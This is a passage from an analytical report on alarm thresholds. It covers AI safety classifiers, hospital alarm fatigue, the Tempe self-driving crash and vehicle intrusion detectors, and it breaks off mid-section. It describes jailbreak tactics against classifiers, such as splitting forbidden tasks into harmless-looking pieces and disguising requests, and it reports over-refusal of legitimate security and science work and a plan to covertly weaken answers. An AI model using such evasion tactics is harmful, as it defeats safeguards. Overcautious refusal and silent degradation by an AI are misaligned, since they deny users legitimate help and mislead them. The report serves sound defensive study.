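The robustness results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table, because the counts are small. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries to the production system, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries. That interval includes the measured rate of every other system. Even if the production system were no more robust than the last generation, there would be about a one in nine chance of finding at most one vulnerability. The evidence is somewhat better for the three newer systems combined. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries,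 less than half the last generation's rate, and chance would produce a gap that large in their favour roughly one time in 20. These calculations treat queries as independent, which is optimistic because one tester may send thousands of variations on an idea.

The systems also guarded different models, and a model that refuses more dangerous requests on its own makes its classifiers look better. Anthropic doubts that this had much effect on the comparison between the first two systems, because its earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. Anthropic also changed the questions and the testers' rewards before testing the cascade.

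Comparing the systems by the time testers needed gives a slightly different result. Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the last-generation system, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none for the cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme found at least one, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the production system in about 1,700 hours, and the one high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours.

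### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first tier checks the topic, using a fast classifier to detect whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model assesses how dangerous the response is and blocks it if the risk is high. A biology student's homework may therefore go to the second tier every time. The first tier runs several classifiers in parallel, and a flag from any one of them sends the message to the second tier. This is the "either" rule from above, used at the stage where false alarms do the least harm.

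For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If one of them raises an alarm, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check shows whether the content is harmful. A false alarm then makes the user wait briefly.

In the system card for GPT-5.6, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives the share of high-risk test cases that the two tiers caught together:

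| | Prompt | Response | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher than the other two, so they presumably count a conversation as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the response. If so, and if all three columns of the table cover the same conversations, correlated errors reduced the benefit of checking both. If misses were independent, the monitors would have missed 12.3% × 10.3% = 1.3% of biology cases, but they missed 5.2%. In cybersecurity, they would have missed 5.1% but actually missed 19.4%, only slightly less than when checking the response alone.

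OpenAI says it trains the model's own refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. In another test, the GPT-5.6 safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that testers wrote while attempting six tasks related to new biological threats.

We can't rank the two companies' systems from these figures. OpenAI measured detection on cases it had chosen to be difficult, including borderline requests, which a monitor can miss without giving an attacker much help. A detection rate is also hard to interpret without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. Anthropic counted successful attacks per thousand attempts by people who could keep adapting.

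An outside test of biology requests gives both error rates, but for the model and its safeguards together. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested which requests the systems refused, including answers that avoided giving any real help. OpenAI reports the results:

| Model with safeguards | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

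The newer system refuses 16.7 points more of the harmful requests and 3.7 points more of the harmless ones, a slope of about 4.5. If one biology request in 1,000 were harmful, the change would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 220 times as bad as a false refusal, which is easy to believe for biological weapons. But the test's harmless requests are probably closer to dangerous topics than most users' questions are, so the 4.7% false refusal rate is unlikely to apply to ordinary traffic.

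Adaptive testing also found weaknesses that a fixed set of cases would not show. OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. The testers could read the second tier's reasoning and see its decisions immediately, which ordinary attackers cannot do. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

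### Smoothing scores over time

A classifier that monitors an answer as the model writes it produces a new score for every token (a word or piece of a word). False alarms therefore add up over a long answer, as they do over the requests in a session.

Smoothing reduces this problem by averaging recent scores, so that one odd token cannot stop the answer. In training, the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* averages its logits over the last 16 tokens. In use, it keeps an exponential moving average instead:

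new average = (1 − w) × old average + w × latest score

The weight *w* determines how quickly the average forgets old scores. The system only has to store one number instead of the last 16 scores.

The drawback is a delay. Suppose the threshold is 0, harmless tokens normally score −5, and one harmless token mistakenly scores 10. In a different answer, the text turns harmful and every token from then on scores 5.

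| Smoothing | Highest average after the mistaken score | Harmful tokens written when the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 (false alarm) | 1 |
| Average of 4 tokens | −1.3 | 3 |
| Average of 16 tokens | −4.1 | 9 |
| Average of 64 tokens | −4.8 | 33 |
| Moving average, w = 2/17 | −3.2 | 6 |

In this example, averaging four tokens is enough to prevent the false alarm, and a longer window mainly adds delay. A longer window helps when mistakes last several tokens, as real ones often do, for example over the length of a chemical's name. The operator can choose the window by replaying harmless answers and known attacks and recording the false alarm rate and delay for each length. She has to recalibrate the threshold for each length, since smoothing changes the distribution of the scores.

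Smoothing also affects what the probe learns. Anthropic's training labels apply to whole exchanges, so two answers can begin with the same harmless paragraph and have opposite labels. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that paragraph. Anthropic therefore gives most weight to the tokens where the probe gives the highest harm scores. This weighting lets the probe score the paragraph as harmless and heavily penalises confident mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

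The acceptable delay depends on what can happen before the alarm. A delay of nine tokens is about seven words, which would rarely matter in a long set of laboratory instructions. But an AI agent can delete a database with a shorter command, and a harmful passage of eight tokens would never set off the 16-token alarm in the example. An operator can check each complete command before the agent runs it. For ordinary text, she can hold back the last few tokens until the average has caught up, though the user then sees everything a moment later.

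## Alarms that people must act on in vehicles, aircraft and hospitals

A chatbot can hold back a few words while a second check runs, but a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres for every second its software takes to confirm a hazard. If the car brakes hard for a hazard that isn't there, the driver behind may run into the car. A pilot who looks down at a false warning stops watching something else. Someone who gets many needless alarms may respond slowly to one that matters.

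### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. No attacker was involved. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a rule Uber had added to avoid false alarms.

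When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real. The driver could take over during that second, but the car did not alert her. Uber feared that without the delay the car would make violent manoeuvres to avoid nonexistent hazards. That fear was reasonable, since in 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car.

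| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and starts the one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The driver turns the wheel |
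| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The software did not brake hard even after the delay, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent the collision, and by then braking could no longer prevent it.

By the NTSB's figures, an attentive driver had to start braking about two seconds before impact to stop in time, so an alert at 1.2 seconds would have come too late for a full stop. Immediate automatic braking would have slowed the car, though perhaps not by much, because the software limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph, or in the low twenties with the looser limit that Uber adopted later.

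Better detection would have gained more time than removing the delay. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber later made the software keep those positions and allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

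The NTSB accepted that a brief delay can be technically reasonable in a system under development, but objected that the delay, together with the policy of not braking just to soften a crash, removed layers of protection. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking during self-driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

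This left the driver as the last safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. So a designer can't justify a high braking threshold by assuming that the driver will catch whatever the software misses. A false alert does less harm than needless hard braking, so alerts can have a lower threshold, like the milder responses in the previous section.

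Uber eventually removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing its cars at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash, so the result doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at the higher speed.

### How needless alarms slow people down

*Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, or one every 105 seconds. Hearing alarms this often can cause alarm fatigue, a loss of sensitivity in which staff respond late or not at all.

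Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as valid if the monitor read the patient's condition correctly, and as actionable if it was valid and warranted treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about patients' conditions were valid but only 13% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, the figures were 39% and 1%.

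The monitor was wrong in about a quarter of the intensive care alarms, but 87% of the alarms were needless for the nurses. The 87% figure matters more for an alarm that interrupts someone.

Bonafide and colleagues then measured how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in, after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. These are the modelled averages:

| Needless alarms from the same patient in the past two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
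|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The pattern fits alarm fatigue, but the study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. A nurse with a very sick patient may get more alarms and have less time to answer them. The top intensive care group contained only 27 alarms. On the ward, the median response in the raw data was fastest in the top group, although that group's slowest responses were much slower than those in the other groups.

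If needless alarms do cause delays, a more sensitive setting can save fewer people. In intensive care, nurses reached 75% of alarms within eight minutes in the group with the fewest needless alarms and fewer than half in the group with the most. Suppose one setting detects 90% of emergencies and keeps nurses in the first group, while another detects every emergency but puts them in the second. Nurses would reach about 68% of all emergencies within eight minutes under the first setting and fewer than half under the second.

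However, staff ignore some alarms more than others. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish hospitals. About 85% were technical, caused for example by a loose electrode. One nurse compared the result to "the boy who cried wolf". Yet staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds, and less severe ones after 132 seconds.

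Responses to the severe alarms also slowed less when the department had more alarms. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the median response to severe alarms by one second, while only about five extra alarms an hour caused the same delay for the less severe ones. These times measure how quickly alarms were confirmed on the monitor, not how quickly patients got help.

HealthDay reports a similar difference in a later study from Bonafide's hospital. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were critical, and nurses answered those in about a minute on average. The median response time for all alarms was 10.4 minutes. An operator can therefore keep responses to the most urgent alarms fast by making those alarms rare and easy to recognise, if the detector can distinguish them from the rest.

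### Wider limits and longer delays

A hospital can reduce alarms by widening the limits, so that only more abnormal readings set them off. It can also add a delay, so that an alarm sounds only if the reading stays abnormal for some time.

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates from recorded alarms that lowering the blood oxygen limit from 90% to 88% might remove 30% of low-oxygen alarms, adding a ten-second delay might remove 42%, and doing both might remove 55%. These figures are upper bounds, and according to the study, the safety of the changes is debatable. Some hospitals have made such changes anyway. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes an intensive care unit that lowered its oxygen limit from 90% to 88% in 2016 and lengthened the alarm delay from 10 to 15 seconds.

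Delaying alarms is attractive because many are short. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay could have silenced nearly all of these short alarms, but staff would have heard each of the remaining roughly 73,500 alarms 30 seconds late.

Changing alarm settings may not be enough to relieve staff. One intensive care unit added a ten-second delay to its oxygen alarm, switched off several heart-rhythm alarms and trained its nurses. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* concludes that these measures were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

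There is much less evidence about missed emergencies. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* notes that the studies recommending alarm delays had not measured patient outcomes. In its own data, several alarms preceded each of 17 emergency calls for resuscitation, but this doesn't show whether those alarms would have sounded in time with wider limits or longer delays.

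*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a newborn unit that was more careful. It changed alarm limits and delays in steps, and tracked both the number of alarms and the share of time that babies' oxygen stayed in the target range. The oxygen measure could reveal harm even if no baby had an emergency. A hospital could also replay recordings of past emergencies at the new settings and measure how much later each alarm would have sounded.

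### Flagging unreliable outputs in aircraft

An aircraft's crew has even less time for needless alarms than a nurse does. Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, propose a way to flag a neural network's doubtful outputs so that a human expert has to examine only those. The method works as follows:

1. Run the network on the input and record its answer.
2. Make 1,000 copies of the input, changing each value at random by up to a chosen radius.
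3. Count how many copies get the same answer as the original.
4. Accept the answer if the count is above a threshold, and flag it otherwise.

The idea is that an adversarial input often sits in a small pocket of the wrong class, so many of its randomly changed copies fall outside that pocket. This differs from measuring the distance to the decision boundary, because an input may be close to the boundary in one direction and still keep its label in nearly all 1,000 copies.

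Both the radius and the threshold depend on the class that the network chose. For each class, Katz and colleagues took ordinary pictures that the network had classified correctly and made adversarial versions with projected gradient descent. They tried 150 radii with every possible threshold and kept the pair with the highest value of:

0.3 × share of ordinary pictures accepted + 0.7 × share of adversarial pictures flagged

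These weights imply a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one input in 100,000 were adversarial, they would be right only if a miss were about 233,000 times as bad.

Katz and colleagues tested DEM on CIFAR-10, so the "airplane" class contains small photographs of aircraft, not data from a cockpit. The table shows some results for one of their two networks:

| Class chosen by the network | Ordinary pictures flagged | Adversarial pictures flagged |
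|---|---|---|
| Frog | 1% | 99% |
| Ship | 12% | 96% |
| Airplane | 37% | 92% |
| Cat | 49% | 91% |
| Average of all ten classes | 27% | 93% |

An older detector, based on the network's internal activity, flagged 21% of ordinary pictures and only 48% of adversarial ones. DEM is clearly better at catching these attacks, but its false alarm rate is far too high for a crew. With a camera that classified one picture a second, DEM would produce about 16 false alarms a minute.

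Katz and colleagues say that their results as a whole do not meet aerospace certification standards. The guidance they cite limits the probability of the most serious failures to one in a billion per operating hour. If every miss led to such a failure, even the frog class, with its miss rate of 1%, would meet that limit only if dangerous inputs occurred at most once in ten million hours.

A second version of DEM has two thresholds. It accepts inputs with a high count, marks those with a low count as adversarial and sends only the ones in between to a person. Katz and colleagues aimed for at least 80% of the inputs marked as adversarial to be real attacks, but their formula gives ordinary and adversarial inputs equal weight. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, then at the same error rates only about 0.4% of the marked inputs would be real attacks. Rejecting the marked inputs automatically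 would spare the crew some work, but nearly all the rejected inputs would be harmless.

The attacks in these tests targeted the network, not DEM. An attacker who knew about DEM could look for an altered picture whose random neighbours are also misclassified by the network.

### Intrusion detectors in cars

The computers in a car exchange short messages over a shared network called the CAN bus. The network has no built-in way to check who sent a message, so an attacker with access to it can send false readings or commands. In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) tested five detectors that classify each message by its eight bytes of data. They altered harmless messages to cause false alarms, altered attack messages to avoid detection, and measured the two effects separately.

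On unaltered messages, the neural network raised false alarms on 0.09% of harmless messages, compared with about 0.2% for the other four detectors. But it missed 25% of attack messages, while the others missed about 11%. The table compares the neural network with extra trees, a detector that combines many randomised decision trees. The attacker used projected gradient descent and could change each byte by up to 5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

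| Attack scenario | Neural network: harmless messages flagged | Neural network: attack messages missed | Extra trees: harmless messages flagged | Extra trees: attack messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random messages | 0.1% | 4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| False speedometer reading | 0.4% | 21% | 0.1% | 19% |
| Reverse lights turned on | 0.4% | 46% | 0.3% | 50% |
| Reverse lights turned off | 0.1% | 86% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
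| False coolant temperature | 1.8% | 100% | 0.1% | 67% |

Both detectors resisted induced false alarms much better than induced misses, so testing only the harmless messages would have made either one seem robust.

The neural network's complete failure on false coolant temperatures needs careful interpretation because it is based on only six altered messages. The network had also missed all 88 unaltered attack messages in that scenario. It had no false alarms there because it raised no alarms at all, so the attacker did not need to alter messages to avoid detection.

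Hossain and Moriano consider extra trees the most robust choice overall, but in this table it did slightly worse than the neural network in both reverse-light scenarios, even though the attacks were designed against a neural network. The study also doesn't show that the altered messages would still have the attacker's intended effect on the car.

These rates are per message. If a network carried 1,000 messages a second, a false alarm rate of 0.09% would produce nearly one false alarm a second, so the car would have to combine evidence from many messages before warning the driver.

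### Where attacks differ from accidents

People's time and attention are just as limited during an attack. A driver who needs two seconds to stop for a pedestrian also needs two seconds to stop for a hazard caused by a forged message. A detector that catches 95% of attacks is much less useful if people respond in time to only half of its alarms. An operator can test the whole system by adding simulated attacks to the normal stream of alarms and counting how many the staff deal with before the deadline.

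Delays are riskier against an attacker. A patient's oxygen level changes regardless of how long the alarm waits, but an attacker who knows that it waits ten seconds can keep each disturbance to nine. Uber's rule would likewise have given anyone able to fool the car's sensors a predictable second without hard braking. One remedy is to add up short disturbances. If an alarm also sounds after a total of 30 seconds of abnormal readings in any ten minutes, four nine-second disturbances in that time will set it off.

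Failure statistics can also mislead when someone attacks the system deliberately. If two sensors each fail once in 10,000 hours and their faults are independent, they will rarely fail together. But an attacker can target both at once, and can reuse an input that works on every vehicle with the same software. The calculation for DEM, in which dangerous inputs occur once in ten million hours, makes sense for accidents but not when someone creates such inputs on purpose.

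Attackers can also exploit what staff have learned from ordinary faults. If most technical alarms come from loose sensors, staff can sensibly treat them as less urgent, so an attacker would want the attack to look like a loose sensor. An attacker could also cause false alarms before the real attack. In the coolant scenario, altering harmless messages raised the neural network's false alarms from none to 746 in about 41,000 messages. The hospital studies suggest that people would then respond more slowly to a real attack, but the alarms in those studies weren't caused deliberately, so we can't use them to estimate how much more slowly.

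## A deployed example: the safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Companies rarely explain publicly how they set an alarm threshold, but Anthropic has explained several of its choices for Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. Anthropic has since changed the safeguards at least five times, through three updates to Fable 5 and two successor releases.

### What the safety margin is

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. The extra classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, for attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers, and for work on building frontier AI models.

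When a classifier fires in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app tells the user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, software that calls the model directly gets a refusal unless its developer has turned on the same fallback. A false alarm can therefore leave a developer with no answer, while an app user still gets one from a weaker model.

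Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. Finding software vulnerabilities is ambiguous because attackers and defenders both do it, while building a chain of exploits is plainly harmful. Anthropic wants to block ambiguous and harmful requests. It also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful, and calls this band the safety margin. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

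Adding a safety margin amounts to setting a low threshold on a suspicion score. It differs from the alert margin discussed earlier, which has a measurable width and covers both sides of the decision boundary. The safety margin covers only benign requests, and Anthropic shows it in a diagram without a scale, so outsiders can't tell how wide it is.

Anthropic says it put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and planned to improve precision later. One test suggests that coverage was good. In ExploitBench, a model tries to build working attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flags came after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done some work before the alarm. A real attacker would also try to disguise the tasks, which the benchmark does not do.

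### What the launch figure measures

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is a rate per session, not per request, and a session can contain one request or hundreds. In the earlier example of 50-request sessions, flagging only 0.1% of requests interrupted about 5% of sessions.

The published figure is the share of all sessions in which a classifier fired, including any real attacks, so it isn't a false alarm rate either. If attacks are rare, nearly all the flagged sessions were harmless, and the false alarm rate per session is close to the published figure. But that depends on what counts as a false alarm. Anthropic intends to block some requests from companies testing their own networks for weaknesses, even though those companies are doing nothing wrong.

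Anthropic has used the term "false positive" in two ways. In June and August, the term included harmless requests that the company had chosen to block as part of the safety margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 applies it to uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", which would exclude deliberate blocks. Someone comparing the company's statements over time could mistake this change of definition for an improvement.

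An average over sessions also doesn't show who gets blocked, as in the earlier example of the Welsh speakers. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* makes this objection to the 5% figure.

The figure for the separate safeguard on frontier AI development is much smaller, at 0.03% of traffic. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's production weapons classifiers would have refused in the shadow test described earlier. The AI development safeguard was originally invisible. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's plan to weaken the model's answers without telling the user, for example by modifying the prompt. Two days after the launch, Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic had apologised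 after an outcry and made the safeguard visible.

Another critic, mkotlikov, points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that 0.03% measures how often the safeguard fires, not how often it is wrong. Invisible false alarms are also harder to correct, because a user who sees a refusal can try another model, while one whose answer was weakened without notice may blame the prompt.

### Harmless requests that Fable 5 blocked

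Security researchers started complaining within hours of the launch. *I guardrail di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (Bai, 2026) reports that Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said Fable 5 refused anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, thought it was reacting to keywords. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, agreed that the safeguards were a little too sensitive. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology.

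These complaints show what kinds of harmless requests the classifiers blocked, but not how often. Benchmarks give a better idea of the rate, because answering an exam question does no harm. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from several independent testers:

| Test | Share of tasks that triggered the safeguards |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | about 8% |
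| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 38% to 44% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

The GPQA range comes from two scores that the testing company Vals AI published. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The difference, about 38 percentage points, is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right. Opus 4.8 may also have gotten some of the refused questions wrong, which would add at most 7 points to the refusal rate.

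This is consistent with the launch figure, because few sessions consist of graduate science questions. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But the rate on science questions is more informative for scientists than the average.

Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and promised to narrow them. It also argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was far better than a refusal. The GPQA result supports this for exam questions, since Opus 4.8 answered at least 84% of the refused ones correctly. The result is less reassuring for professional research, where people use Fable 5 for its greater ability, which is also why Anthropic restricts it.

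### The bypass and the export controls

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

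Meanwhile, Anthropic tested whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

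Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, trained to recognise the reported behaviour. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the extra false alarms. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop an attacker who tried something else.

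If Anthropic is right about the other models, the miss itself did almost no harm, so the cost rule would give little reason to inconvenience programmers to prevent others like it. But the miss also led to every customer losing access to the model for 19 days. An operator who expects a government to react this way has to include that reaction in the cost of a miss, even if the attack is harmless.

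### How a wide margin can contain a bypass

A wide margin can make a bypass less useful, because the attacker has to get through a band of harmless requests before reaching the dangerous ones. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, with ambiguous requests starting at 60 and harmful ones at 80. A jailbreak disguises requests so they score lower than they should.

| Threshold | Reduction in score | Original scores of the requests that now get through | What the attacker gains |
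|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (no margin) | 15 | 60 to 74 | Ambiguous requests |
| 45 | 15 | 45 to 59 | Only requests in the safety margin |
| 45 | 40 | 45 to 84 | Everything in the margin, all ambiguous requests and some harmful ones |

With the threshold at 60, the weaker jailbreak gives the attacker help with tasks such as finding vulnerabilities. At 45, the same jailbreak unlocks only requests that were probably harmless, but the classifier also blocks those requests for ordinary users.

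Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it stays within the safety margin or reaches some ambiguous requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. By June 30, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor.

Real jailbreaks don't lower every score by the same amount. One that makes a very dangerous request look like homework would push its score below the margin, and the classifier would miss it, much as an altered picture can end up far on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

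An attacker can also avoid sending suspicious requests. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1, the next version, and reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers split a forbidden task into pieces that Anthropic's rules allow, such as bug fixes and small utilities. Four of the ten led to a working exploit, and in all four a second, less capable model supplied critical parts.

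Each piece looked harmless by itself, so a margin wide enough to catch the pieces would have blocked a lot of ordinary programming. A better defence is to examine many requests together. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the safeguards on the latest models monitor use across multiple requests.

After the export controls, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria:

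- How much the jailbreak adds to what the attacker could already do
- How many different harmful tasks it works for
- How little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- How easily other people could find it

The first two criteria help estimate how much harm a miss would do, and the last two help estimate how often attackers would use the jailbreak. An operator needs both estimates to decide whether a new jailbreak justifies a stricter threshold.

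### The August retraining

On August 7, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier. In consultation with experts, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the list of what to block and allow, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It then retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users could ask about symptoms and lab results with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, but the fallback model was by then the newer Claude Opus 5.

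Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The main text of the announcement gives no miss rate. Without one, the 85% figure can't show how much the classifier improved. Suppose users send 1,000 harmless biology requests and 10 dangerous ones:

| Classifier | Harmless requests flagged | Dangerous requests flagged | Total fallbacks |
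|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 900 | 10 | 910 |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 130 | 7 | 137 |
| Better classifier | 127 | 10 | 137 |

Both changes cut fallbacks by 85%, but the higher threshold lets three dangerous requests through. An operator who tracked only fallbacks would not notice the difference.

According to Anthropic, the August update moved the boundary and made the classifier better at distinguishing benign from dual-use requests. Fallbacks can also fall because the company decides that a type of question no longer needs blocking, even if the classifier is no better at recognising danger.

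Anthropic could separate these effects by labeling one collection of requests under a single set of rules and comparing the two classifiers' detection rates at the same false alarm rate.

### Verified access as a threshold for each user

Even a good classifier will struggle to tell defenders from attackers when both send the same words. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, studied this problem before Fable 5 existed. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes 2,390 interactions from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, but the language models refused 12.2% of them.

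Models refused 43.8% of requests to make systems more secure, 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and none of the requests to analyse logs. They were 2.72 times as likely to refuse when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". The study measured the models' own refusals, not those of a separate classifier with an adjustable threshold, so its rates can't be used as estimates for Fable 5. But Palmiotti and Suiche described a similar problem.

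Telling the model that the work was authorised did not help. When the researchers removed such statements from refused prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Anthropic found the opposite mistake in Mythos 5.1, which accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. An attacker can make the same claim as a defender, so the operator needs evidence from outside the conversation.

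Anthropic collects that evidence through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, which give vetted users more permissive safeguards. At the June launch, it planned to give selected biologists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. The threshold can therefore vary by user and subject, which is consistent with the cost rule, as in the earlier example of verified security teams.

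Anthropic also controls access by task. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan code for vulnerabilities, and Claude Enterprise customers can use the product without joining the Cyber Verification Program. They get help with a defensive task but not unrestricted use of the model.

Verification can make the public threshold stricter, though. Suppose 100,000 cybersecurity requests include 10 attacks, and the users who send half the harmless requests move to a verified programme. The base rate among the remaining requests rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,000. Under the cost rule, the operator should then flag requests at about half the previous likelihood ratio. Students and independent researchers who can't get verified would have more of their requests blocked.

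A verified account is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so the operator still has to monitor it. Companies need to get verified before an emergency, because one that applies during a break-in may not get access in time.

### Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and the Opus models

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with new cybersecurity rules and the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. The new rules let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but still block searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable files that software companies distribute. Defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program.

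Anthropic also chose what it called a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. The comparison seems to be with Opus 5, whose safeguards trigger less often. Fable 5.1 still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch.

Three tests help show whether the classifier had improved:

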